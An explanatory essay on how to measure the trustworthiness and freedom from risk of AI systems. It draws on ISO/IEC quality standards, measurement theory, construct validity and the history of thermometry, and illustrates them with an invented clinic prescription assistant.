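# Measuring trustworthiness and freedom from risk in AI systems

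## Quality characteristics, measures and the gap between them

In software engineering, quality means the degree to which a system satisfies the stated and implied needs of the people and organisations it affects. This is too broad to test all at once, so standards bodies divide it into characteristics such as reliability, security and safety, and engineers write requirements and look for measurements for each one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a widely used set of these characteristics in the Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE) family of standards, numbered from 25000 upwards. Two of the characteristics, trustworthiness and freedom from risk, matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to let an AI system act on its own, and they are among the hardest to measure.

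The prescription assistant, an invented example, is an AI agent that a clinic uses to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. A patient writes to it in ordinary language, perhaps asking for more of "the small white ones". The agent, which runs on a large language model, works out which medicine the patient means and looks up the record. It checks the dose, the date of the last issue, allergies and any overdue blood test, then either sends a renewal to the pharmacy or passes the request to a doctor. The stakeholders include patients, relatives who write on their behalf, the pharmacist who fills the prescriptions and the doctor who is responsible for the result. Most errors are a nuisance, such as a needless referral or a day's delay. But the assistant could also renew a drug that a hospital stopped last week, confuse two similar names, miss a dangerous combination or reveal one patient's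 record to another. If one of these errors occurred once in many thousands of requests, a short trial would probably miss it.

### Characteristics, models and measures

The draft vocabulary for the whole family of standards defines a quality characteristic as a "category of quality attributes" (ISO, 2026). This definition does not guarantee that the attributes in a category can be measured. Characteristics divide into sub-characteristics. Trustworthiness is strictly a sub-characteristic, though most people call it a characteristic and the difference matters little. A quality model is a defined set of characteristics together with the relations between them.

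A measure, also called a metric, is a variable whose value comes from measurement. According to a January 2026 draft on measuring product quality (ISO, 2026), an evaluator picks a quantifiable property of the product and applies a measurement method to it, which yields a "quality measure element". A measurement function then combines two or more elements into a quality measure. For the prescription assistant, one element might be the number of test requests and another the number that the assistant resolved correctly. The function divides the second by the first. If the assistant resolved 940 of 1,000 requests correctly, its quality measure for functional correctness is 0.94.

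ISO then treats such measures as quantifying the characteristics themselves. This seems harmless when correct renewals are used to measure functional correctness. But a measurement of trustworthiness depends almost entirely on this step, because an irrelevant ratio satisfies the chain of definitions just as well as a good one.

The draft also sets no thresholds for acceptable results because, according to ISO, these depend on the kind of product, the integrity level it needs and its users' needs. That seems right, since a clinic could tolerate 60 failures in 1,000 if they were all needless referrals, but not if they were wrong doses. A clinic that followed the draft would still have to decide whether its results were acceptable.

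### Product quality and quality in use

SQuaRE has separate models for product quality and quality in use. Product quality describes what the product can do under specified conditions. Quality in use describes how using the product affects the people concerned in a stated context. That context includes the users, their goals, tasks and resources, and their surroundings, including social and organisational ones.

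ISO (2023) illustrates the difference in its current product model with two similar terms, interaction capability and usability. Interaction capability is a product characteristic that covers the attributes of an interface that let people complete a task. Usability is part of quality in use, and depends on whether particular users in a particular setting complete the task with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. ISO calls interaction capability a prerequisite for usability, but it does not guarantee usability. The prescription assistant might have a clear message box and quick, well-phrased replies, and still serve a clinic badly if half the patients there prefer to telephone.

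Harm also depends on the context of use. Suppose two clinics install identical copies of the assistant. At one, an experienced pharmacist rings back about any renewal that looks odd; at the other, renewals go straight to an automated dispensary. The risk to patients differs between the clinics even though the product quality is the same. In its standard on quality in use, ISO (2023) therefore makes the context of use a precondition of the whole model and asks users of the standard to specify the context again when it changes.

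The product model has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, a summary from a software-architecture project, lists three for the quality-in-use model: beneficialness, freedom from risk and acceptability. Trustworthiness is part of acceptability and concerns, roughly, people's confidence that a system verifiably meets their expectations. Freedom from risk concerns how far a system mitigates potential risks to money, health, life, society and the environment. Because both are characteristics of quality in use, no bench test of the prescription assistant alone could establish either one. An evaluator also needs to know about the clinic.

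### Six standards that do not fit together

Six documents divide up the work of naming qualities, adapting the names to AI and supplying measures.

| Standard | What it supplies | Published edition | What that edition rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25010 | Characteristics of a product | November 2023 | A revision of the 2011 product model |
| ISO/IEC 25019 | Characteristics of quality in use | November 2023 | A revision of the 2011 in-use model |
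| ISO/IEC 25059 | Both models, adapted to AI | June 2023 | The 2011 models |
| ISO/IEC 25023 | Measures of product quality | June 2016 | The 2011 product model |
| ISO/IEC 25022 | Measures of quality in use | 2016 | The 2011 in-use model |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Guidance on evaluating AI systems | January 2024 | The June 2023 AI models and the 2016 measures |

ISO adapted the models because AI systems break assumptions that suit ordinary software. It notes that an AI system may give different outputs for the same input and that its behaviour may change over time. According to its contents list (ISO, 2023), the 2023 edition of 25059 covers five further sub-characteristics of a product (user controllability, functional adaptability, robustness, transparency and intervenability) and two of quality in use. Intervenability means an operator's ability to step in before harm occurs. The 2023 edition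 also weakens functional correctness, with a note that AI systems do not usually achieve it in all observed circumstances.

As the dates in the table show, the AI quality models came out five months before the new general models, so the committee built them on a 2011 standard that ISO was about to withdraw. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review in the journal *Electronics*, identifies four gaps. Two separate the AI standard from the new product model and the new in-use model. The other two separate each new model from its measures, because ISO last confirmed the measurement standards, 25022 and 25023, in 2022, the year before the models changed. Having different committees maintain the general and AI standards may have contributed to the gaps.

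Safety became a characteristic of products in the 2023 general model, so the AI model, published earlier, has no heading for it. The guidance on evaluating AI from ISO (2024) also follows the older scheme, which lists "trust" as a part of user satisfaction and has no entry for trustworthiness. The 2016 measures predate the trustworthiness sub-characteristic by seven years, so an evaluator who wants an official measure of the prescription assistant's trustworthiness under the current definition will find a definition but no measure. ISO explains in the introduction to its guidance that it does not give exact measurements or thresholds because these vary from system to system. For many sub-characteristics, the entire guidance is a single sentence pointing to a clause of the 2016 measures.

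ISO is revising all four of the documents that lag behind. It numbers the stages of a project in tens, and ISO (2023) lists them as preparation (20), committee draft (30), enquiry on a draft international standard (40), approval (50) and publication (60). On ISO's own pages, as they stood in June 2026, the revisions had got to quite different points:

- The second edition of 25059 was at 40.60, close of voting, according to ISO. The draft, which circulates in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), was open for votes from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026.
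- The replacement for 25023, which will bear the number 25000-23, had also reached 40.60, as ISO records.
- The replacement for 25022, to be numbered 25000-22, was at 30.00. ISO had registered a committee draft and no more.
- The replacement for TS 25058 was at 20.00, which ISO describes as a newly registered project. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 25058*, dates the start of work to 25 July 2025.

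Later sources suggest further progress. By September 2026, arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* referred to a final draft of the AI quality models. In October, the British listing, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 25000-23*, had an entry numbered 25000-23.2 beside the original, which may mean a second round of drafting for the product measures. ISO's June pages show neither the final draft nor the second entry.

The new 25059 should close the first two of the review's gaps, since CEN's text aligns the AI models with both of the 2023 general models and adds safety. The new product measures should close the third; the January draft already has a set of measures for safety. The fourth gap, between the in-use model and its measures, is the one that matters for trustworthiness and freedom from risk, and it is the furthest from being closed. 25000-22 and the new 25058 could supply official measures of these qualities for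 AI, but they are the two projects at the earliest stages. The 2024 version of 25058 offered only guidance, whereas the new version's title begins with "Measurement and guidance" and its abstract mentions a set of quality measures for AI systems.

### Two reasons for the missing numbers

Part of the shortage is due to out-of-date standards and will be resolved when updated ones are published. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* also identifies a more basic problem, which is that many characteristics are difficult to quantify, in traditional software as well as in AI. It cites interviews and a survey of practitioners by Habibullah and colleagues in support. It attributes the difficulty partly to the abstract nature of some characteristics, such as trustworthiness and freedom from risk, and partly to the lack of established metrics for systems "with probabilistic behaviour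 and learnable components". The review gives both reasons in one sentence and does not argue for them at length.

Either reason can apply without the other, though they are easy to confuse because they appear in the same sentence. Suppose the prescription assistant's AI agent were replaced with a conventional program that follows fixed rules and always gives the same answer to the same request. The second reason would no longer apply, since nothing in the system would be probabilistic or learn. The clinic would still be no closer to a number for freedom from risk, because somebody would still have to settle which harms count, to whom, and how a delayed inhaler compares with a wrong dose of a blood thinner. These questions arise because freedom from risk is abstract, whether or not the system uses AI.

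The share of requests in which the AI agent picks the medicine the patient meant is easy to understand, and a pharmacist could check each case. But the agent may answer the same request differently from one day to the next, a patient who phrases the request differently may get a different result, and an update to the underlying model could shift the share overnight. Only the second reason applies here. Sampling and statistics would be needed to address it, but they would not help with the first problem, because a clinic could know the share precisely and still have no argument that it measures trustworthiness.

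The word "established" in the second reason is also ambiguous. The review describes many metrics and criticises the lack of a standardised approach, so the word cannot mean that no metrics exist. In the introduction to its product model, ISO recommends "validated or widely accepted measures" wherever possible, but validation and acceptance are quite different standards of proof. A committee can make a measure accepted by voting for it, whereas validation requires evidence that the measure tracks the quality it is named after. The revisions under way could therefore give AI developers accepted measures within a few years without giving them any more validated ones.

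The review names trustworthiness and freedom from risk as examples of abstract qualities, then proposes measures for trustworthiness and for the environmental and societal part of freedom from risk. It presents all its new measures as a starting point for discussion and leaves empirical validation to future work. So people can write formulas for these qualities, but it is harder to justify believing the results.

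## What makes a number a measurement of an abstract quality

A clinic that sees a score of 0.94 for its prescription assistant needs to know what arithmetic it can do with the number and whether the number measures the quality it is named after. Physicists and psychologists have argued about both questions for more than a century, and AI researchers have recently started to use their work.

### Scale types and the arithmetic they permit

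In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether it was possible to measure human sensations such as loudness. Its members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale they were debating, thought the real dispute was about the word "measurement". *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines it very broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules. It sorts scales into four types by which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them.

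| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Arithmetic that makes sense | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Any one-to-one relabelling | Counting cases, finding the commonest class | Error codes: 1 for a wrong drug, 2 for a wrong dose |
| Ordinal | Also the order | Anything that keeps the order | Also medians and percentiles | Severity ratings from 1 to 5 |
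| Interval | Also equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also means and standard deviations | Date of the last prescription |
| Ratio | Also equal ratios, from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also "twice as much" | Days a patient waits |

Ordinal scales often cause trouble in AI evaluation because graders often rate outputs from 1 to 5. Suppose a doctor rates the errors of two versions of the prescription assistant, where 1 is a nuisance and 5 is a death. Version A makes three errors, all rated 3. Version B makes two errors rated 1 and one rated 5. The mean is 3 for A and about 2.3 for B, so B looks safer. But the ratings only show the order of severity, so the doctor could just as well have written 20 for a death. B's mean would then be about 7.3, and A would look safer. The medians, 3 for A and 1 for B, stay the same under either labelling,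 but B's median ignores the death, so a statistic that is valid for ordinal data can still mislead. Multiplying a severity rating by a likelihood rating has the same problem as taking the mean, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Statisticians have generally refused to treat the table as a list of prohibitions. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, retell a story about a professor accused of selling unusually low football-shirt numbers to first-year students. Shirt numbers are nominal, but a statistician can legitimately average them to test the accusation because it is about the numbers themselves. Many benchmark scores are percentages, which have a limit at both ends and, as Velleman and Wilkinson point out, fit none of the four types well. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often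 gave useful results. Scale types seem most useful as a check on conclusions. If a harmless relabelling would reverse the ranking of A and B, the ranking depends on the choice of labels.

But a number's scale type doesn't determine what it measures. The clinic's 0.94 is a share of requests, and the arithmetic is the same whether the clinic labels it "functional correctness" or "trustworthiness".

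### Constructs, reliability and validity

Trustworthiness is a construct, an attribute that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. Operationalisation means choosing the observable procedures to stand for it. Social scientists have long done this for intelligence, ideology and socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), presented at a fairness conference in 2021, brought the approach into machine learning. It complains that computer scientists tend to treat the operationalisation as if it were the construct.

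One of their examples, from research by Obermeyer and colleagues, is software that picks patients for extra-care programmes in the United States. The programmes are for people with the greatest need for care, but the software predicts what their care will cost. Black patients had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such model selected. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

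A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it on something that has not changed. (This is a different sense from the reliability that ISO lists as a characteristic of products.) If a language model grades the same transcripts of the prescription assistant on Monday and Tuesday and gives quite different scores, the grading is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading as a true value plus an error:

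reading = true value + error

The average of many readings approaches the true value if the errors are random and centred on zero, but not if they tend to fall on one side. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as graders, links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity. A clinic that uses a model as a grader can average out random variation in its scores, but repetition won't correct a grader that always scores long answers higher. According to *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), researchers with an unreliable measure may still have a sound idea of the construct and just need a better instrument, while an invalid measure may turn out to work well for something else.

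Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for it into seven kinds. Two of these are whether the results look plausible and whether they support known hypotheses about the construct.

A measure has content validity if it covers all the relevant parts of the construct. A safety test for the prescription assistant would lack content validity if it asked only about doses, because revealing a patient's record is also a harm. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated. *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of counting remarks that demean social groups in a chatbot's output. A developer could compare human annotators' counts with those of a classifier that looks for the same patterns. Such agreement is good evidence only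 if the other measure is valid. Jacobs and Wallach warn that criminal-risk scores based on arrests will probably agree with one another, even though they all miss crimes that never lead to an arrest.

Discriminant validity requires that a measure not pick up things unrelated to the quality being measured. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to mathematical reasoning. Predictive validity requires that a measure predict relevant facts that were not used to build it. The extra-care software failed this test because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy.

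Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure, including harm from people gaming it. A company that blocked every output its classifier marked as demeaning might also block help for a disabled person who wanted to write about being insulted. Consequential validity differs from the other four types because a bad use of a number does not obviously make the number less accurate. But it matters in a clinic, where people will act on the score.

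Before applying these tests, an evaluator has to know whether the construct produces its indicators or the indicators contribute to the construct. Psychometricians call indicators reflective when the construct produces them, as a person's height produces the readings on a tape measure. Indicators that contribute to the construct are called formative, as with income, wealth, education and occupation for socioeconomic status.

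Reflective indicators should rise and fall together, so an evaluator can drop one with little effect on the measure. For example, the prescription assistant's results on identifying medicines from misspelt names, nicknames and descriptions like "the small white ones" should broadly agree, and a test whose results differed from all the others would be suspect. Formative indicators need not correlate. Freedom from risk at the clinic consists of few wrong doses, few leaked records, few dangerous delays and so on, and the clinic can't infer anything about doses from a perfect record on leaks. If a developer dropped leaks because they didn't correlate with the rest, the remaining indicators would be more consistent with each other, but the measure would no longer cover the same construct.

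### Four levels between an idea and a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme published in 2001 by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and illustrate the levels with the example of demeaning text.

The background concept is everything people might mean by the term, which here covers every social group and every notion of what it is to demean one. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things someone can observe. The evaluators might choose three groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They might then define the amount of demeaning text in an output as the total number of times these patterns occur. They build an instrument only after settling this definition, with annotators, written guidelines,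 training and a procedure for adding up the counts. The measurements are the numbers they get by applying the instrument to a sample of outputs.

Keeping the levels separate helps people locate a disagreement. Wallach and colleagues describe two possible faults in this example. Someone might object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". That is an objection to the systematised concept, and a person can raise it without knowing how to program. Or an auditor might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, which is a fault in the instrument and needs a programmer. If evaluators never write down a systematised concept, people can argue about meaning only by referring to the code, which patients and pharmacists can't easily follow.

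Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers usually go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. SQuaRE likewise lacks a systematised concept of trustworthiness.

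### How often benchmark builders define and defend what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how common these lapses are. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 or 2020 to 2024, depending on the conference. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. A small language model, checked against human labels on 50 papers, cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445. For each paper, one reviewer filled in a questionnaire about the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer mapped the answers onto fixed options, and the first verified the result.

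Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people intend, often had contested targets such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and a paper counted even if its authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

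These percentages are inexact. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is moderate at best, so the review's own measurements are not very reliable. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without submitting them to these conferences. Still, the gaps are too large for coding errors to explain, and they appear in papers that passed peer review at the field's main venues.

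*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers that a benchmark's wide use does not make it valid or suitable for a given context. Authors should name the construct, explain how the metric relates to it and justify the choice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to ask for something similar. In January 2026 it released a draft for comment, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers, in order, defining the evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Asking evaluators to define the objective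 before they pick a benchmark gives readers something to compare the score with, but it does not provide evidence that the score reflects that objective.

### "Abstract, therefore unmeasurable"

So far this has assumed that someone who is careful enough can measure an abstract quality. The best argument against that assumption probably goes like this:

1. Nobody can observe trustworthiness or freedom from risk directly.
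2. To put a number on something that nobody can observe, an evaluator needs a rule that links it to something observable.
3. Nobody can test the rule without already knowing the hidden values.
4. A rule that nobody can test does not produce measurements.

It is hard to dispute that trustworthiness and freedom from risk are hidden qualities, or that measuring a hidden quality requires a rule linking it to something observable. The rule also seems to need some kind of test. If that test requires already knowing the hidden values, nobody can measure either quality. Philosophers of science call this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means lawlike), and it first arose for thermometers. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture slides on the book of that title by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, describes it in general terms. To infer a quantity X from an observable quantity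 Y, we need to know the function that gives X for each Y, but to discover that function by experiment, we need values of X.

Temperature once seemed as unpromising a thing to measure as trustworthiness does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that Aristotle classed hotness with justice and health, as a quality that comes in degrees, and not with quantities such as lines and surfaces. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained, in a passage that NYU quotes, that each thermometer maker kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Setting the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100 helped, but thermometers that matched at those two points still gave different readings between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

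The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true temperature scale by mixing freezing and boiling water in known proportions, calculating the temperature of each mixture, and comparing the result with thermometer readings. At a calculated 40 degrees, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. The chemist John Dalton disputed this assumption, and checking it would have required a thermometer already known to be accurate. At that stage, the argument that temperature could not be measured looked correct.

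In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to reject a rule linking thermometer readings to temperature without knowing any true temperatures. He assumed that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation, so he checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5, and in another 354. Air thermometers did much better. Two that held air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340.

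This refutes the claim that testing the rule requires the hidden values, though Regnault did not prove that air was right. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, someone could always have varied another factor, and scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to proceed. Agreement between quite different instruments, which is convergent validity, also helped. In 1837, according to NYU, Claude Pouillet put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5 degrees with an electrical thermometer he had checked against an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Scientists use their imperfect knowledge to build better instruments, then use those instruments to correct the knowledge. The absolute temperature scale that eventually followed let people say that one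 thing was twice as hot as another, which the Celsius scale does not.

Some physicists set a stricter condition. Norman Campbell, a member of the British committee, held that fundamental measurement requires a way of physically combining things, such as laying rods end to end, and nobody can do that with sensations. But in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed mathematically that physical combination isn't always necessary. If two attributes jointly produce an effect, and the ordering of the effects meets certain conditions, that ordering is enough to construct additive scales for both attributes.

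Being abstract does not make a quality unmeasurable. But Regnault's method depended on there being a single value to find, and freedom from risk may not have one. Two patients who agree on all the facts may still weigh privacy against delays differently, and better instruments would not settle their disagreement.

Jacobs and Wallach describe a dispute of this kind over COMPAS, software that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both sides used reasonable measures, but they were measuring different ideas of fairness, and other researchers proved that no score can satisfy both when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Jacobs and Wallach recommend openly choosing one understanding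 before measuring it. Tests like Regnault's become useful again once a clinic and its patients have made such a choice about risk.

### The operationalist reply

A more drastic response is to deny that there is any hidden quality. The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to wonder what his own figures meant. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" used to measure it. On this view, length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal are strictly two concepts, although Bridgman allowed scientists to keep one name where the results agree. An operationalist about AI would say that trustworthiness is whatever the trustworthiness test measures. The argument that trustworthiness can't be measured would then fail, because no linking rule would be needed.

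Philosophers now mostly regard operationalism, the view that a test defines the quality it measures, as extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports two objections. The first is that every test would automatically be valid. A developer could count polite greetings, call the total "trustworthiness" and be right by definition. The second, argued by the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that concepts would multiply without limit. Each benchmark would have its own trustworthiness, and replacing a few questions would create another, so nobody could say that a new test was more accurate than an old one. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when people took it out of context. Later psychologists kept a milder version, in which they expect to revise an operational definition as they learn more. That seems a reasonable attitude to a first measure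 of trustworthiness.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood's eighteenth-century temperature scale shows the limits of the stronger version. His kilns were too hot for any thermometer, so he based the scale on how much pieces of clay shrank. An operationalist could have treated this as a new concept with its own measure, but people wanted to know how Wedgwood's degrees related to ordinary ones. His conversion put one of his furnaces at 21,877 degrees Fahrenheit. The chemist John Daniell objected that such figures could not be right, because they put silver's melting point several times higher than red heat, and anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Daniell had no better thermometer, but he knew enough about fire, fuel and metal to see that the number was wrong. Similarly, a pharmacist who keeps catching wrong doses could reject an assistant's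 high trustworthiness score without having a rival test.

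## Trustworthiness as a property of the system and as a belief about it

A trustworthiness score could describe the prescription assistant itself or what patients and doctors think of it. Somebody has to decide which before a pharmacist can reject the score. ISO and IEC have published a definition of each kind of trustworthiness, sixteen months apart.

### Four measurements under one name

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* vocabulary (TS 5723, 2022) defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The 2023 standard on quality in use, as arc42 reproduces it, defines it as the extent to which users and other stakeholders have "confidence that their expectations are met in a verifiable way". The change from ability to confidence turns trustworthiness from a property of the assistant into a belief people hold about it. Under the 2023 definition, a newspaper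 story about another clinic's assistant could lower this assistant's trustworthiness even if nobody changed its software.

The phrase "in a verifiable way" also has a different effect in each definition. Under the 2022 definition, someone must be able to check that the assistant meets expectations, which according to a note includes measuring this and demonstrating it with objective evidence. Read literally, the 2023 definition makes verifiability part of what people are confident about, so a patient who wrongly believes that a pharmacist checks every renewal would count towards a high score.

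Neither definition sets a minimum for the expectations, so a clinic could raise the assistant's trustworthiness by persuading patients to expect less. Stakeholders' expectations can also conflict. A patient may want a renewal within the hour, while the doctor wants every doubtful request held back. According to the ISO/IEC notes, which characteristics are relevant depends on the context. The notes list fifteen examples, including accountability and usability.

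*Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* adapts the 2023 definition to AI by requiring "justified confidence" that the system behaves as expected. The added word "justified" excludes the patient with the false belief about the pharmacist. It also means that a survey is no longer enough, because somebody has to compare people's confidence with how the assistant performs. That comparison is only a rough test of justification, because confidence can be justified but wrong. This might happen if a clinic runs a careful trial that happens to contain no difficult requests.

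Two other influential documents give lists. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, has seven characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which come from an expert group, ask for AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements:

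- people can oversee the system and still make their own decisions
- it is safe and stands up to errors and attacks
- it respects privacy and handles data properly
- its decisions can be traced and explained
- it treats people fairly and is accessible to all of them
- it takes account of its effects on society and the environment
- somebody is answerable for its results

In 2020 the group turned these into a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI. The two lists overlap a good deal, but NIST's list of seven has no separate heading for human oversight or environmental well-being.

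A checklist suits the European requirements better than NIST's characteristics. NIST calls trustworthiness a "social concept" that is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and warns that addressing the characteristics individually will not ensure it. An assistant that met six of them but had a serious privacy fault would be untrustworthy on this view. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. It is now revising the framework.

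| If trustworthiness is | The clinic needs | The result could improve, with the same software, if |
|---|---|---|
| People's confidence | A survey of patients, doctors and pharmacists | The assistant gets good publicity |
| An ability of the system | Tests against written expectations | People lower their expectations |
| Justified confidence | Survey answers compared with error records | People learn the real error rate |
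| A list of characteristics | A checklist with a threshold for each item | The developer writes better documentation |

Researchers who start from the "ability" definition still have to decide what to test. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition and tests systems on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. For an agent such as the prescription assistant, evaluators would examine the whole sequence of actions as well as the final answer, and report a result for each dimension. They can add tests for a particular use, but the dimensions are fixed in advance for every system. The definition, however, refers to what stakeholders expect, and patients may not expect low energy consumption, which counts under efficiency.

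Other researchers have chosen quite different qualities. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) compares several lists, including two with no terms in common. The Trustworthy Software Foundation lists safety, reliability, availability, resilience and security, while Thiebes and colleagues list beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

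Chance and colleagues treat trustworthiness as the result of an objective assessment against standards, and deliberately set users' trust aside. Yet they define a trustworthiness quality as a property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption", given stakeholders' views. A friendly tone of voice might well meet that definition. It seems hard to define a system's own qualities without bringing in beliefs about the system, even for people who are trying to avoid it.

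### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, use the definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust in organisations. Under that definition, trusting someone means being willing to be vulnerable to their actions because one expects them to do something important, whether or not one can monitor them. Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour, such as sending the assistant a request and taking whatever the pharmacy hands over. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, likewise treat trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour as distinct, and the clinic could easily find one without the others.

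Suppose the assistant answers within minutes and patients love it, but it cannot read hospital letters that arrive as scanned images, so it keeps renewing drugs that a hospital has stopped. Patients trust and rely on it, and they would give it an excellent score in a survey until somebody was hurt, but it isn't trustworthy for this task.

The developer then fixes the fault, and the new version passes every test the clinic can devise. The assistant is now sound, but patients have heard about the earlier errors, so they don't trust it and go back to the telephone. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) links trust that exceeds trustworthiness to misuse, and trustworthiness that exceeds trust to disuse. Disuse can also harm people, for example if a patient runs out of an inhaler while waiting for someone to answer the phone.

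If the clinic closed its telephone line, every patient would use the assistant, including those who distrusted it. Usage figures would show complete reliance but would not measure trust. Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure and social conformity can also produce behaviour that looks like trust. Conversely, a patient may think highly of the assistant and still ring the doctor about a blood thinner because the stakes are high.

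A system can also be trustworthy for one person and not for another. Schlicker and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for software that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. Two people, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want 90% accuracy. The software is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it is accurate enough only for the first person. If nine in ten patients had light skin, overall accuracy would be 93.5%, and anyone who saw only that figure would have reason to think the software was good enough for everybody.

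Schlicker and colleagues' other example keeps the software's accuracy constant and varies the user. If users ask whether the software will do better than they would themselves, a novice may accept 85% accuracy while an expert may demand 95%. They conclude that trustworthiness is always relative to a person's standards, even though the system's characteristics are not. So the choice between "property" and "belief" is slightly misleading. Whether the assistant meets a written standard is a matter of fact, but people can reasonably set different standards.

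### Whether software can be trustworthy or only reliable

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier described trust as depending on someone's goodwill. She gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on any goodwill towards them.

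Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), based trust on interests, arguing that people trust someone when they think that person has their own reasons to take the truster's interests seriously, often because both sides want the relationship to continue. Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 Reith Lectures and later work, objected to the common aim of increasing trust, because people can trust swindlers. She thought the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that ordinary people can assess.

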